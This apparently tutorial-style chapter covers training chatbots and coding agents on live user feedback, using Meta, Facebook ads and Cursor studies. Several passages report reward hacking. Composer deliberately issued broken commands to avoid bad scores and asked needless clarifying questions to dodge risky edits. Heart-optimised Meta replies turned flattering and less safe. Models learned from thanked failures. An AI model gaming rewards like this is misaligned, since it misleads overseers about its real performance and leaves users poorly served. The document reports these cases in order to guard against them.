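To pick a pair for comparison, the software generated 16 answers to a prompt and used 100 small networks, attached to the preference model, to predict which answer would be chosen in every possible pair. It then picked the pair on which the predictions varied most. If the task were to classify a comment as positive or negative, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would be useless because they mean the same thing, while comparing "Positive" with "Neutral" would be informative.

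In earlier versions of continuous updating, quality collapsed after a certain number of batches. The usual training signal for an answer is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so answers that are likely to lose get a negative signal. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal.

They also predict that a million choices could eventually replace a billion. This extends a fitted curve to 5,000 times more choices than they tested, so it is a guess about scaling. A preference model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices and judged the final policies. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn one model's preferences, but real raters may be less consistent, and they take days to answer.

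The appliance company can't ask its raters for 64 labels and then wait for a new model. It could still choose pairs the same way, by training five preference models with different random seeds and labelling the pairs on which they disagree, but Asghari and colleagues didn't test this with infrequent rounds. It should also choose some pairs at random, because accuracy on pairs chosen for their difficulty doesn't measure how well the preference model does on ordinary traffic.

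### Turning what users do into data

Live users also provide feedback for free. Meta's character team recorded whether users gave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, wrote a comment, or continued the conversation within ten minutes. For most of these reactions, the team trained a model to predict the reaction from the conversation and the chatbot's reply.

Edits can be more informative. If the appliance company's staff check some of the assistant's drafts before sending them, each corrected draft forms a preference pair with the original. Business outcomes, such as whether the customer contacts the company again about the same problem, are closer to what the company cares about, but they arrive late and depend on many things besides the reply.

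Reactions are hard to interpret because most people never react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a missing thumbs-up doesn't mean the answer was bad, so the data contains no definite negative examples. It also notes that some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction, whatever their quality.

Users' follow-up messages provide more information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on these messages without labels. The method compares the model's original answer with the one the same model would have given if it had already seen the user's next message, and trains the model towards the second. If a customer replies "No, the lid leaks, not the base", the model can usually work out what it should have said. Training on real conversations from WildChat improved instruction following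 and general alignment scores without reducing other abilities.

Customers can be pleased with an answer that later turns out to be wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's attempts, selected using the reactions of simulated users. One system for classifying reactions counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. In customer-service tasks, where the user couldn't see whether the agent had completed the job, the system classified the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts used for training were still failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

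The kettle customer could easily do the same. She might thank the assistant for promising a refund by Friday, and the company would record a success on Tuesday, before it knows whether she received the refund.

### Should predicted reactions be a reward?

Teams at Meta have tried repeating the cycle with live product data and reached different conclusions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, as about 0.1% did. They tested the model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them optimized for hearts. The model's average score for each version's responses to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the share of messages that received hearts in live A/B tests.

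They then added the predicted hearts to the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). Giving hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the live heart rate by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, or about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages if the usual rate applied. Safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell more with the larger weight. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and strong optimization could produce sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

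The number of hearts users gave was a good measure of a new chatbot as long as nobody trained the chatbot to get more of them. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but probably because satisfied users do both. Getting a user to give more hearts wouldn't necessarily make them return.

Nie and colleagues, working on Meta's characters, decided against using predicted reactions as a reward in reinforcement learning. They give four reasons:

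1. Feedback comes late. People rarely react to a useful clarifying question but may give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows it, so the prediction model favours long answers over questions.
2. People often react at the end of a conversation, when characters are saying thank you and good night, so the model learns to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
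3. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic roleplay and image requests. A prediction model can do well by recognising the use without judging the reply.
4. The model pays too much attention to how happy the user already was in earlier turns.

Late feedback and end-of-conversation reactions push the policy towards worse replies. A topic's usual ratio or a user's existing mood affects every reply to the same prompt, so it largely cancels out when GRPO compares them. But a prediction model that relies on these clues has learned little about which reply is better.

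Meta's character team therefore used predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations only as extra scores when ranking answers for rejection sampling. The preference model, trained on raters' choices, still provided the main score. Ranking is safer partly because training once on the best of a few answers doesn't change a policy much, but it stops being safe if a team repeats it often enough. Han and colleagues also chose the best of only four answers, but they trained this way for about 10,000 steps.

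### Advertisements and code

User behaviour works better as a reward when it measures something specific. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained AdLlama, a model that suggests alternative wordings for advertisements. Facebook advertisers had often run several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the better one. They trained a preference model on the pairs and ran PPO against it, with a penalty for length.

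In a ten-week test in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers were randomly assigned either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true increase could be much smaller than 6.7%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their texts, a sign that they liked its suggestions.

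This data avoids most of the problems on Meta's list. Thousands of people see the same text, so one person's mood has little effect. Each pair compares texts for the same product, which removes differences between topics, and there is no conversation that the model could end with flattery. An advertiser has to approve every text before anyone sees it. Still, clicks are only a proxy for sales, and the project trained on past data in a single round, so it doesn't show what happens when a model learns from clicks on its own advertisements.

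Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, does train its models on reactions to their own output. Its completion model suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

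$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion is therefore worth making only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

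Composer also learned to exploit loopholes during training. Cursor had discarded examples in which the agent used a tool incorrectly, so the agent could avoid a bad score on a task it would probably fail by deliberately issuing a broken command. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

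Meta's thumbs-up data discouraged clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many. A team therefore can't assume it knows whether a behavioural reward will make a given behaviour more or less common, and has to track how often the policy produces clarifying questions, refusals, edits and goodbyes.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users, because they are trying to get something done and notice when it fails. The argument is more convincing for code than for customer support, because a programmer can run the program within minutes, while the kettle customer has to wait until Friday to find out whether the reply was right. The appliance company should use customers' reactions mainly to find conversations worth labelling, such as those that ended with a thumbs-down or led to a second complaint. Raters who know the returns policy can then decide which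 reply was better.

### Consent, privacy and locked prompts

A customer who asks about her kettle hasn't necessarily agreed to let the company train a model on her message. The company should say plainly, before the chat begins, that it would like to use conversations for training, and let people refuse without losing access to support. In the European Union, it also needs a legal basis for training on personal data, separate from the one for answering the question, so a lawyer should review the plan before the company saves any logs for training.

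Software should remove personal details before raters see a conversation. Nie and colleagues use both fixed rules and models to check for high-risk identifiers before any traffic reaches annotation or training. A crude filter can remove facts that raters need. If it deletes every date, for example, raters can't tell whether a customer's return period has ended, so the software should replace a delivery date with a phrase like "40 days ago".

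Customers may withdraw consent to the use of their conversations, so each preference pair needs a record of the conversation it came from. Withdrawal is easier to honor when each round retrains from the starting model, because the company can delete the conversation and leave it out of the next round. It also has to delete any SFT answers based on that conversation. If a company updates its model continuously, as Cursor does, each new version builds on earlier ones that were trained on the deleted conversation.

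New traffic also makes it easier for evaluation prompts to end up in the training data. The company already splits its data by customer, and it should keep each customer on the same side of the split in every round. Then if a customer's March conversation is in the locked set, her June conversation can't be used for training. Nie and colleagues also kept the conversations they sampled for evaluation completely separate from those for training, and they updated their evaluation prompts periodically.

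The original locked set shows whether the policy has lost any earlier abilities, and the recent set shows how well it handles current questions. When staff write training examples to fix a failure they saw on a locked prompt, they should stop using that prompt for evaluation.

### How long to wait between rounds

The right interval depends mainly on how soon the company can tell a good answer from a bad one.

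| Project | Time between updates | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's code completion | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions |
| Cursor's coding agent | As little as 5 hours | Edits and follow-up messages, usually within an hour |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | About a week | Crowdworkers' comparisons |
| Meta's characters | About a month | Raters' comparisons and seven-day A/B tests |

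A team can train new models more often than it releases them. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its code suggestions. To choose which one to ship, it tests each candidate offline, has its own staff use it, and runs A/B tests.

The appliance company has 20,000 conversations a week and counts a problem as solved if the customer doesn't come back within 14 days. If each arm of an A/B test gets a quarter of the traffic, the company needs about two weeks to reach the 9,300 customers per arm that its test requires. It then waits another two weeks for the last results. With two weeks for labelling and three for training and testing, a full round takes about nine weeks. On a monthly schedule, the company would release each version before it knew whether the previous one had helped.

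The company could check more often whether a new round is due by having raters label 300 random pairs of answers from the live policy each month. If the preference model's accuracy on those pairs is 70%, the margin of error is about five points, small enough to detect a drop like the 15 points Meta's September preference model lost on the next batch. If accuracy holds up and customers aren't raising new kinds of problems, the company can wait to start another round.

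Some changes can't wait for a full round. A new returns period, for example, should go into the prompt the same day. For urgent faults in safety or style, Nie and colleagues used DPO on a small set of preference pairs as a patch. The company should test a patched model as carefully as any other release, and add the new pairs to the pool so that the next policy learns the correction too.
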